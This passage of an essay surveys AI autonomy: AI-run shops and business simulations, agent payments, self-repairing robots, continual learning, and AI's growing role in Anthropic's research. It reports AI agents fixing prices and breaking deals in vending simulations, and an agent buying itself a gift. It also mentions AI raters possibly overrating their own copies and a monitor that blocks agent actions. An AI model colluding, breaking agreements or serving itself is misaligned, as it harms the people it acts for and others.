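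Renting makes this condition much easier to meet. In November 2026, both Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to TecAdmin. An agent that produced 100 million tokens in a year would pay $4,000 for that output, plus the cost of its input. The solar-powered server would cost about $80,000 a year in hardware alone. Renting costs less because the agent shares the servers with other customers. An agent with its own hardware would need to earn many times more, unless it could keep that hardware busy with paid work.

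### Shops run by AI agents

The first experiment began in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers in the office chat. It lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost.

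A second phase used newer models and better tools, including a record of what Claudius had paid for each item. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the agents largely eliminated loss-making weeks as this phase went on, and that the business grew to include machines in New York and London. One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, which raised its prices and made its promises more realistic.

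Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, which helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the executive approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds. The two agents shared many weaknesses, which is unsurprising because they ran on the same model.

Claudius remained easy to exploit. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law forbids this. When a colleague reported shoplifting, it offered him a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Reporters at The Wall Street Journal drove a similar shop to financial ruin. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the agent started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several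 bottles of wine and a live fish.

People also did a lot of the shop's work. They delivered the goods, filled the shelves and helped the agents out of trouble with customers. Claudius could not pay suppliers, because Anthropic had withheld a payment interface so that a person would check each purchase. If the shop did not pay the people who helped, its profits overstate what it could have earned alone. Andon Labs has sometimes charged for such help. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), it had by then installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with total sales of over $14,000. It offered the agents ordering and restocking for a fee.

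In 2026 the company gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card to open a full-sized shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna made nearly all the design and stock decisions and hired two people. It did not schedule anyone for opening day, but got one of them to come in at the last minute.

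The lease costs $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). If Luna sells goods for twice what it pays for them, it needs sales of $15,000 a month, or about $500 a day, to cover the rent, and more to cover wages and computing. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) cited a local news report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. A human manager might well have failed too, and the founders had said from the start that they didn't expect large profits. But Luna chose the merchandise, so it is partly responsible if customers don't want what the shop sells.

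Andon Labs also leased a café in Stockholm and put an agent called Mona in charge. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported on its first two weeks, when curiosity about the AI probably brought in many of the customers. High early sales also don't show that the café covers its costs.

### A simulated year of business

Tests in real shops are slow and hard to compare, so Andon Labs also built a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model runs one vending machine for a simulated year, starting with $500. The model looks for suppliers online, negotiates by email, moves goods from a store room to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. The machine's location costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model fails to pay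 for more than ten days in a row. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

On the September 2026 leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra came first with $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. An open-weight model, GLM-5.2, reached $8,314. The best agents used their tools at a steady rate all year and found goods at low prices. Weaker agents trusted people too much. Futurism describes a run in which GPT-5.1 paid a supplier before getting an order specification, then learned that the supplier had gone out of business.

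These balances are still low by human standards. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The best score has risen by about $822 a month, and at that rate it would take almost five years to reach $63,000. But GPT-6 Astra beat the previous record by more than five months' worth of progress, so it may take less time.

A rough estimate suggests that the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, could pay for its own computing. Each run takes 60 to 100 million output tokens, which would cost $2,400 to $4,000 at the November price of GPT-6.2 Astra. Input would add at most about $3,300, if the agent sent 6,000 messages at the limit of 69,000 tokens that *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* gives. The highest computing bill would therefore be about $7,300, roughly half of GPT-6 Astra's gain of about $15,000. Paying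 someone $20 a day to visit the machine and refill it would cost another $7,300 a year, leaving about $400.

In the simulation, the best agent roughly breaks even under unfavourable assumptions and makes a reasonable profit under better ones. Neither it nor the estimated human strategy earns enough to pay for a server of its own. The larger uncertainty is how well the simulation predicts real trade. The simulated customers cannot work together against the agent the way the reporters did, and Luna's shop suggests that finding customers is harder when no program generates them.

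Some of the agents' methods would also be illegal in real business. In a version where several models run competing vending machines, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing scheme that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a later contest in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it.

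### Whose account pays

Outside a simulation, a person or company with legal standing has to be responsible for such a scheme, because software generally cannot own property or sign a contract in its own name. Andon Labs signed Luna's lease, provided the credit card and formally employs the staff, with guaranteed pay. It also helped with permits, which Luna sometimes struggled with. If the shop stops paying rent, the landlord will have a claim against Andon Labs. Andon Labs can also cancel the card at any time. Luna's budget therefore gives it latitude to spend but no property of its own.

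The same holds when agents trade for individuals. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold goods for the company's staff. One agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls, which it had chosen as a gift to itself. It explained that the employee it represented had allowed it one such purchase under $5.

Payment companies have built systems for this kind of delegated spending, and Zvi wrote in *AI #196* in November 2026 that commerce by agents was "rising rapidly". Most of these systems let the agent draw on somebody's existing account, within limits. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published in September 2025, lets the agent give a shop a payment token that works only for that seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from the same month, uses digitally signed records of what the user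 has authorised, which a bank can check if there is a dispute. With both protocols, the money normally comes from a person's or company's card or bank account, and the account holder can withdraw permission.

With cryptocurrency, an agent can pay for things without a bank account, using only the secret key to a digital wallet. Under x402, a protocol that the exchange Coinbase introduced in 2025, a website responds to an agent's request with a price, and the agent pays it to receive the data or service. The payment is often in a stablecoin, a token that tracks the value of an ordinary currency. An agent could in principle hold the key to a wallet that has no person's name on it. But the key has to be stored on a computer, and whoever controls that computer can copy the key and spend the money. The issuers of the main stablecoins can also freeze them.

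An agent could lose access to the model it runs on even if nobody could take away its money. After Anthropic disabled Fable 5 in June, no customer could buy access to it, though an agent with money could still have paid for a different model.

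## Self-repair and self-production

The fourth test of full autonomy is whether a system maintains itself and, in the fullest case, produces its own parts, as bacteria constantly do. An agent that could pay all its bills would still stop when its servers wore out, unless somebody replaced them. Some machines can detect faults, restart failed programs or swap modules, but people and factories still make nearly every replacement part.

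### How a living cell produces itself

A bacterium's enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions, turn food into more of the cell's own material. Some enzymes make the fatty molecules of the membrane, without which the enzymes would drift apart and the reactions would stop. Enzymes wear out, so the cell keeps building new ones from the instructions in its genes, and some of these enzymes copy and repair the genes.

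Maturana and Varela call this kind of self-production autopoiesis. *The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models* (Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez, 2008) quotes their full definition, which describes an autopoietic system as a network of processes that make, transform and destroy components, and sets two conditions. The components must interact in ways that keep regenerating the network that produced them, and they must make the system a distinct unit in space, as the membrane does for the bacterium. A car factory is also a network of processes that make components, but it does not regenerate itself, because it produces cars and not factory equipment.

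A cell also has to manage what crosses its boundary. Water tends to flow into a cell whose contents are saltier than its surroundings, and enough water would burst it. The cell prevents this by using energy to move ions (charged particles) across its membrane with pumps it makes itself. Moreno and colleagues argue that autonomy requires this kind of control as well as self-production, so they don't count a candle flame as autonomous. A flame can recover from a small puff of air because its heat restores the upward flow of air that feeds it, but it only reacts and cannot select one action over another.

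Varela later wanted to include systems that don't make their own parts, so in 1979 he proposed that every autonomous system has organisational closure. This means that its processes depend on one another to arise and continue, and together form a recognisable unit in whatever space they exist. As Froese and colleagues point out, this is nearly the definition of autopoiesis without the physical making and breaking of components. In a nervous system, for example, the activity of each group of neurons depends on the activity of others, although neurons do not build one another. "Closure" here means this mutual dependence, not isolation.

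### Does self-production come in degrees?

Varela, Maturana and Uribe counted robots as non-autonomous because a robot continues to exist whether or not it operates. Better navigation or planning would therefore not change their verdict. *Enacting Plant-Inspired Robotics* points out that, by this tradition's standards, plants are genuine agents but robots that carry out complex information processing typically are not.

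Varela wrote in 1979 that if his account of living systems as autopoietic was right, people could make them at will, and that whether they should was an ethical question. But he said no one could build one gradually, because there could be no intermediate systems.

The case for this strict view is that a nearly complete loop may not last. If a cell makes 99 of the 100 enzymes it needs, it will eventually run out of the last one and then lose the other 99 too. But it is hard to decide what the system has to make. Humans cannot make vitamin C, and without it their tissues break down. A defender of the strict view can classify the vitamin as food rather than a component the body fails to produce. But then a robot's designer might try to classify replacement motors as food too, and the definition alone doesn't settle how much processing separates food from a spare part.

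Bickhard avoids the problem by treating autonomy as a matter of degree. A robot that recharges itself contributes a little to its own persistence, one that also replaces a broken leg contributes more, and a bacterium contributes far more than either. In 2006 Xabier Barandiaran and Alvaro Moreno suggested counting the constraints a system generates for itself, meaning structures such as membranes and pumps that channel matter or energy. Moreno and colleagues add that Maturana and Varela treat the organisation of living things as the same throughout evolution, which leaves no way to describe an organism becoming more autonomous.

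Nobody has turned these proposals into an agreed measurement. It is unclear, for instance, how many self-made sensors would count as much as one self-made motor. The two views may also be less opposed than they seem, since there could be a sharp threshold at which a system produces everything it needs and many degrees of partial self-maintenance below it.

### Precariousness and simulated cells

The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argued that, besides closure, the processes must be precarious, meaning that each would run down or stop without the support of the others. The system therefore has to keep working to exist. In *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, Beer and Di Paolo (2023) separate three kinds of fragility. Roughly, a whole system can fall apart (systemic), its processes can fail without one another (processual), and its material can decay without a flow of energy (thermodynamic).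 They illustrate all three with a glider, a pattern of five cells that travels across the grid of the Game of Life, a simple computer simulation.

Precariousness conflicts with ordinary engineering. IBM's zSeries servers of the early 2000s ran for several decades, on average, before failing. An engineer would count this as progress toward autonomy, because a machine that rarely breaks needs little outside help. In Di Paolo's view, a machine has no reason to maintain a durable part, so durability contributes nothing to constitutive autonomy. The engineer's view is more useful for judging how much a system depends on people. While its original wheels last, a rover needs no more help from mechanics than one that can make its own wheels.

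Researchers also disagree about whether a simulation could be autopoietic. *Autopoiesis* (Varela, Maturana and Uribe, 1974) includes a computer model of a minimal autopoietic system. Particles move around a grid, and a catalyst turns some of them into links. The links join into a chain that surrounds the catalyst and stops it from drifting away. Links decay at random, but the catalyst keeps producing new ones that can fill the gaps.

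Inside the grid, the chain and the catalyst seem to maintain each other. Some researchers accept this as real autonomy within a computational world. Others hold that no computational entity can be autopoietic, even in principle. Froese and colleagues list Varela himself among them, citing a 1997 paper of his. One argument for their position is that the simulated membrane does nothing to maintain the computer's memory, chips or power supply. Anyone can pause the program for a year and the membrane will still be there, which is not true of a real cell.

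Much of this disagreement is about scope. The simulated cell may maintain itself against decay within the grid while depending completely on other people's hardware outside it. Similarly, a software agent may keep its own records in order and restart its own tools, but its model file will remain on a disk whether or not the agent ever runs again.

### Autonomic computing

Engineers have mostly had a more modest aim than self-production, which is to reduce the work of looking after a machine. In 2003 two IBM researchers set out how the company's idea of autonomic computing might work. Kephart and Chess (2003), in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, warned that computer systems were becoming too complex for even skilled people to install and maintain. They described four kinds of self-management:

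- Self-configuration: a new component registers itself, learns how the rest of the system is set up and adjusts to it, following policies that people have written.
- Self-optimisation: the system experiments with its own settings, of which a large database may have hundreds, to run faster or more cheaply.
- Self-healing: the system detects, diagnoses and repairs local faults in software and hardware.
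- Self-protection: the system defends itself against attacks and against failures that spread, and uses early warnings to prevent them.

Each component in the design has a manager program that runs in a loop. The program monitors the component, analyses the readings, plans a response and carries it out, using stored knowledge at each stage. The component could be a disk drive, a database or a whole online service.

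Kephart and Chess give an example of how such a system handles a fault. An accounting program installs an upgrade with five new modules. Minutes later, automatic tests compare its results with those of the old version and find errors in three modules' output. In one case, the old version gives $1,102.98 and the new one gives $102.98. The system immediately restores the old version, so the accounts stay correct while it looks for the cause.

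When three modules produce wrong output, only one may be faulty and have passed bad data to the others. A diagnostic program therefore looks up which modules depend on which, reads their logs and infers which one is faulty. It then sends a report to a software developer, who corrects the module for a future upgrade.

The system detects the fault, limits the damage and finds the cause, but a person makes the repair. Kephart and Chess also allowed for a system that finds a matching patch in a library, installs it and tests the result. Such a system would make the repair without a person, although someone would have had to write the patch earlier.

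### Cloud services and agents that edit their own code

Cloud services now routinely do some self-repair, often without diagnosing the fault. Kubernetes, a widely used program that Google released in 2014, runs software across many machines. An engineer specifies how many copies of a program should be running, say five, and Kubernetes keeps comparing this number with the actual one. If a machine holding two of the copies stops sending its regular signal, Kubernetes waits a few minutes and then starts two new copies on other machines. It responds the same way whether the cause was a burnt-out chip or a loose cable.

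This method can keep a service running through thousands of failures, but it uses up working machines. Suppose a service needs 900 of its 1,000 machines, and 5% of the working machines fail each year. Without new hardware, about 950 would be left after one year and 903 after two, and the service would soon have too few. So people still have to make and install the machines. They also write the program that Kubernetes restarts, and if a bug makes the program crash at start-up, every new copy will crash too.

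An AI agent could fix a bug of that kind, including one in its own scaffold. The scaffold is ordinary code, so an agent with permission to edit it can debug it just as it would the online shop's payment routine. But the agent may break the loop that lets it act, and then it cannot correct the mistake. A separate program has to restore the last working version, as in the accounting example.

A flaw in the model's weights is harder to repair than one in the scaffold, because correcting it takes more training and can't be done by rewriting one line. AI now helps people train new models, but an agent that has repaired its scaffold still relies on others for its weights, its operating system and all of its hardware.

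*Recompositional Robotics* (2026) describes a robot that could search a logical model of its own hardware, software and behaviours for a combination that suited its mission. During a search-and-rescue deployment, it detected three times, each for a different reason, that it was unfit for the task. Each time, it worked out a new combination in under seven seconds on its own computer. It made the software changes and rewrote its plan of behaviour itself, but for the hardware changes it sent instructions to a human teammate wearing an augmented-reality headset.

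The robot had enough computational autonomy to choose its own repair but no hands to carry it out. With a robotic arm and a box of spare parts, it would not have needed the teammate for the repair, but it would still have depended on the people who made the parts.

### Robots that survive damage or replace a part

Some robots can keep working after losing a part. In March 2026, a team at Northwestern University presented legged robots built from modules, each with its own battery, motor and circuit board. Live Science's *AI compressed billions of years of evolution into seconds* reports that an evolutionary program designed the robots' bodies and that the team assembled the best ones. In simulations of broken and missing limbs, the remaining modules adapted and kept the robot moving. This is damage tolerance, not repair, because each loss leaves the robot with fewer working parts.

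A system can detect damage without being able to repair it. The bricks in *Smart Cellular Bricks for Decentralized Shape Classification and Damage Recovery* (2025) can recognise the shape they form together without a central controller, but they cannot move. They would need motors or a machine that carries bricks to actively repair themselves.

A group at Columbia University has gone further with what it calls robot metabolism, in which a robot grows or repairs itself by taking in parts from its surroundings or from other robots. According to Columbia Engineering, lead researcher Philippe Wyder considers this necessary for true autonomy because robots must sustain themselves physically as well as think. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) requires that any physical help come from robots made of the same components, and that the outside world supply only energy and more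 of those components.

Their component is the Truss Link, a 280-gram bar that can extend from 28 to 43 centimetres and has a magnetic connector at each end. One link can only crawl forwards and backwards. Three can form a triangle that steers around obstacles, and six can form a pyramid that moves by toppling over. If the pyramid picks up a seventh link and uses it as a walking stick, it moves about two-thirds faster down a 10-degree slope.

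In the repair experiment, a pyramid replaced its walking stick. It first latched onto a spare link lying on the ground. The old link then contracted fully, pulling back its magnets, and dropped off and rolled down the slope. The pyramid toppled twice to get into position, lifted the spare and swung it inside its frame. It was walking with the new link a little over six minutes after the start.

The link that Wyder and colleagues call "dead" still had to work well enough to detach. Truss Links are programmed to detach when their charge gets low, but in this test a command triggered the sequence. A link with a jammed motor would presumably stay attached. A human operator also controlled the robots from a keyboard in every physical experiment, sometimes by starting a pre-programmed movement. The robot could physically carry out the repair, but a person noticed the problem, found the spare and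 decided what to do.

The operator's work was difficult. In another experiment, Wyder and colleagues took 37 attempts to fold a flat shape into a pyramid, changing the floor and obstacles along the way. Robots also crawled off a 30-centimetre ledge, broke apart and tried to reassemble. Some succeeded, but in several attempts links rolled out of reach.

To see what would happen without an operator, Wyder and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of 20 minutes in which links moved at random. Six links formed a flat shape in 44.3% of the runs, partly because the links started close together, but no pyramid formed. They conclude that links could still "grow" on their own with enough time. This is possible, but it may take very long. Since none of the 2,000 runs produced a pyramid, the true rate is probably at most about one pyramid per 670 runs, or one per nine days of random movement.

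People also supply every part of a link. Wyder and colleagues build the links from off-the-shelf parts such as motors, batteries and magnets, and the materials for each link cost more than $200. The robot treats a link as a single unit and cannot repair anything inside it.

### Copying a robot from spare modules

*Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026), from the same laboratory, takes the idea further and describes a robot that assembles a copy of itself. Each robot consists of three or five identical modules, each with motors, a battery, a small computer and magnets at both ends. An operator steers the parent to loose modules one at a time until it has twice as many modules as it started with. The new modules fold into a second body, and the two robots then pull apart by moving in opposition.

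Zhang and colleagues completed this once with each of the two body shapes. They have not tested whether the copy can produce a copy of its own. They judged by eye whether each module had docked, because the hardware could not confirm it.

Even if the process ran without an operator, the robots would still depend on a factory for their modules. If every five-module robot made one copy in each round, ten rounds would turn one robot into 1,024, and people would have made all 5,120 of their modules. The parent also keeps all its original modules, so copying doesn't renew its worn motors. *Self-Concern Across Scales* distinguishes self-replicating machines, which assemble copies from supplied materials, from self-producing ones, which continuously generate their own parts.

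### A robot that forms a new part inside its body

A moth-shaped robot from the University of Tartu and the Italian Institute of Technology comes a little closer to producing its own parts, because it can form a new sensor from chemicals that circulate through its body. Robots usually leave the factory with all the sensors they will ever have, as Kardoudi (2026) observes in *Robot moth grows new sensor using its own blood*.

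In *Receptogenesis in a Vascularized Robotic Embodiment* (Pankratov, Zinatullin and colleagues, 2026), a pump sends liquid through channels in the robot's 3D-printed plastic wings and thorax, much as blood-like fluid flows through a real moth's wings. The liquid contains pyrrole, a small organic molecule, and soaks about a hundredth of a millimetre into the plastic. About a minute of strong ultraviolet light then makes the pyrrole molecules join into polypyrrole, a dark material whose electrical resistance drops when more ultraviolet light hits it.

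Before this treatment, the body did not respond to a weak ultraviolet lamp. Afterwards, the lamp lowered the body's resistance, and a small processor reacted by heating a wire that moved the wings. The sensor still worked after more than four months in storage.

The researchers mixed the chemicals, placed gold electrodes where the sensor would form, started the circulation and used a mask to control which area the light reached. An external supply powered the wings. Pankratov and colleagues say that a central controller could eventually determine when the robot needs a sensor, but they did not build one. They also describe the chemistry as a single pathway with a predetermined result, so the robot could not have formed a different kind of sensor.

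The moth made its new sensor from simple chemicals, whereas the Columbia robots only rearranged finished modules. The sensor can trigger a wingbeat, but it does not help produce anything else, including the pump, the channels or more pyrrole. In a bacterium, by contrast, a new enzyme may help make the membrane, the genes or other enzymes.

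## Learning after release and building successor models

The fifth test of full autonomy is whether a system learns from its own experience. A program that restarts after a crash returns to its earlier state and will crash again for the same reason. AI agents of late 2026 can write down a lesson and read it later, but the model they run on usually stays the same until its developer trains it further or replaces it. Agents also do a growing share of the work of building new models, though people still direct it.

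### Relying on the designer's knowledge

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig wrote in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than its own perceptions and learning. One of their examples is the dung beetle, which fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance to its nest. If someone takes the ball away on the way there, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. Its evolved behaviour assumes that it still has the ball, and the beetle cannot tell when that assumption is wrong.

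Russell and Norvig suggest giving an agent some initial knowledge as well as the ability to learn, since an agent that started with none would have to act at random until it had some experience. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns where dirt usually appears will do better than one that keeps its factory settings, and after enough experience its behaviour may depend very little on what its designers assumed.

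*A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (Pittman, 2024) reviews the field's definitions of autonomy. Some researchers define it as the ability to learn and adapt, but most definitions concern acting without human involvement. It seems better to treat learning and acting without human involvement separately, because a robot with a fixed program can work alone for years.

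A language model does not fit neatly into Russell and Norvig's distinction. Its designers did not write its knowledge by hand, but most of it comes from text other people wrote, not the model's own experience. Reinforcement learning is closer to experience because the model learns from its own attempts. But the developer chooses the tasks and defines success, and this learning normally stops before customers use the model.

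### What can change after release

A model's weights usually stay fixed after release. One reason is that a host runs the same weights for many customers, so training them on one customer's work would change the model for everybody unless the host kept a separate copy for each. Another is that if the weights changed every day, the model would no longer be quite the one the developer tested. Some developers let customers pay for fine-tuning, which is extra training on the customer's own examples, but a person has to choose the examples and start the process.

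The model's input, or context, does change during a session. If a user corrects a mistake, the correction stays in the input and affects later outputs. Researchers call this in-context learning. It takes effect immediately and needs no training, but it is lost when the session ends or the scaffold removes the correction from the input.

Stored notes last beyond a single session. The scaffold gives the agent a file or database to write to, and puts some or all of the contents into the model's input at the start of later sessions. The notes are text outside the model, so they affect its output only when the scaffold or the agent retrieves them.

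### A lesson in a notes file

Suppose the online shop's coding agent runs its payment tests and half of them fail. It spends 20 minutes looking for a bug in its latest change, then finds that every failed test stopped after exactly 30 seconds. It sends a request directly to the bank's test server, gets a reply after 45 seconds, and concludes that the server is slow and the code is fine. It raises the time limit to 60 seconds, the tests pass, and it adds a line to its notes: "Bank test server can take 45 seconds to reply. Set the limit to 60 before running payment tests."

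A week later the owner asks for a different change. The new session starts with the same weights and no record of the first session, but the scaffold loads the notes. The agent sets the limit to 60 seconds before running anything, and the tests pass on the first run. The fifth test requires this kind of learning.

However, the agent keeps only what it wrote. It did not record how it told a slow server from a faulty program, so if a delivery company's server slows down next month, it may spend another 20 minutes investigating the wrong cause. It could have written a more general note, but it would have had to guess which lesson would be useful later. The agent also retains nothing from practice that it can't put into words. A programmer who works in an unfamiliar language for a month becomes fluent in it, whereas the agent gains only the tips it has collected. And if the bank replaces its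 server, the note will be out of date and nothing will alert the agent.

Notes can also get worse as they accumulate, because they take up space in the input and the agent has to condense them. In *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), Qizheng Zhang and colleagues had a model repeatedly rewrite its notes from a set of tasks in simulated phone and computer apps. After 60 steps the notes ran to 18,282 tokens, and the agent completed 66.7% of tasks. At the next rewrite the model cut the notes to 122 tokens, and the success rate fell to 57.1%, lower than the 63.7% it reached without notes. The researchers' remedy was to add and edit short, separate entries instead of rewriting the whole file.

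### Why new training damages old skills

Putting lessons into the weights would avoid the limit on space and might improve skills as well as store facts. But training on something new damages what the model could do before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Continual learning is the attempt to keep adding knowledge or skills without this loss.

Forgetting follows from how training works. Each step changes the weights w slightly, in the direction that most reduces the error on the new material:

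w ← w − η∇L_new(w)

where L_new is the error on the new material, ∇L_new is its gradient (the direction in which that error rises fastest) and η is a small step size. The error on old material, L_old, does not appear in the rule. For a small step, it changes by about

−η (∇L_old · ∇L_new)

The old skill also improves if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, because their product is then positive, but its error rises if they point in opposing directions. Some conflict is likely because the same weights are used for many skills, and the rule does not correct it. Mixing old examples into the new training helps, but somebody has to keep those examples and pay for the extra computation.

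Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta measured how much a model forgets when it learns new facts in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). They taught a model new facts and then retested it on an older set of general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% when they trained all its weights, and by 71% when they trained only a small set of added weights, a common method that needs fewer computing resources. Their own method used a model with a large table of memory slots that uses only a few slots for any one input. They updated only the slots that the new facts used much more than ordinary text did. The model learned as many new facts as with the other two methods, and its score on the old questions fell by 11%.

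Other researchers have had models produce their own training material. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), a model read a passage, wrote out its implications and trained on what it had written. It then answered questions about the passage without being able to see it. After training on the passage alone, the model answered 33.5% of the questions correctly. The figure rose to 47.0% after reinforcement learning had rewarded the model for writing more useful material. But as the model trained on one passage after another, its answers about the earlier ones got worse. The method also relied on people to supply the questions used to judge which material was useful.

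By January 2026, *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) had reported a more encouraging result. The method shows a model a worked example in its input, then trains the same model to respond similarly without the example. The training targets come from the model itself, so they differ less from its existing behavior than human-written answers would. A single model trained this way learned several skills in turn and kept the earlier ones, which it tended to lose under ordinary fine-tuning.

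All three studies used only a few skills or facts and a known set of tests, and people decided what was worth keeping. An agent working for years would encounter thousands of lessons, some of them false, and would have to make that decision itself.

### How much of the research AI does

Most improvement therefore still comes when a developer trains a new model. If AI systems came to drive this process, with each generation building a better one, this would be recursive self-improvement. People also use the term for the much weaker case in which AI helps human researchers, and some of the disagreement about how close recursive self-improvement is comes from confusing the two.

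In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed figures that AI companies could publish regularly to show how far the process had gone. It included a first set of figures from inside Anthropic. The most widely reported was that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

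Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes the scale behind this estimate. Epoch AI developed the scale, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic put more than 90% of its research and development at AL3 or above, and none at AL5.

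Anthropic had its own models produce the ratings from internal work records, including Slack messages. This is a weak point, because a model might overrate the contribution of other copies of itself, and work that leaves a clear written record may be the kind that AI does most. Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. If the same raters made the same errors in February and August, the steep rise is more trustworthy than the 26% figure.

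Supervision at AL4 also doesn't require a person to read everything. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked their actions before they ran and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviewed records afterwards and passed about 50 cases a week to people.

### Why a faster coder is not an equally faster laboratory

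The share of work that AI does differs from how much it speeds up progress. Anthropic reported eight times as much code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period, but warned in *When AI builds itself* that this figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain because it measured the quantity of code, not its quality.

To see why, suppose a project's time is split equally between coding and other work, such as choosing questions and interpreting results, and AI speeds up only the coding. If coding becomes eight times as fast, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.56 of its old time, so the team works about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the team's speed. A discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa notes that engineers could likewise never produce more than twice as much code if the two kinds of work had to stay in fixed proportion.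 An eightfold rise in code output suggests that they have changed how they work, or that each line now contributes less. One participant described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* applies a stricter standard to an earlier Anthropic figure, a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview. Taken literally, the figure means that AI helps the company as much as having every technical employee work four times as fast without it, including in meetings and when thinking. The essay's author considered that very unlikely.

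OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and it reports a median answer of 40%. If 60 people with agents are worth at least 100 without them, the agents make each person at least 1.67 times as productive. That gain is large but far smaller than estimates based on counts of code, and OpenAI's agents still fail at most research tasks that take four to eight hours.

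### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing power, headcount, AI use and benchmark scores, including scores for models Anthropic had not released.

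METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times. In the main measurement, which uses Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

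Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR offered two explanations for that lower figure. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

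METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, although other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2, so AI made progress about two-thirds faster. Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect on their own work. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people put little effort into their answers and faster individuals do not mean an equally faster company.

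Readers cannot check the most important inference, that AI is the main cause of the faster progress. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a defence printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgment for the 80% figure. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's staff also disagreed among themselves.

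Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In August it had said in a public report that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that in the private version of that report Anthropic called it plausible that the true factor exceeded two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. METR's staff agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

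### Google DeepMind's different answer

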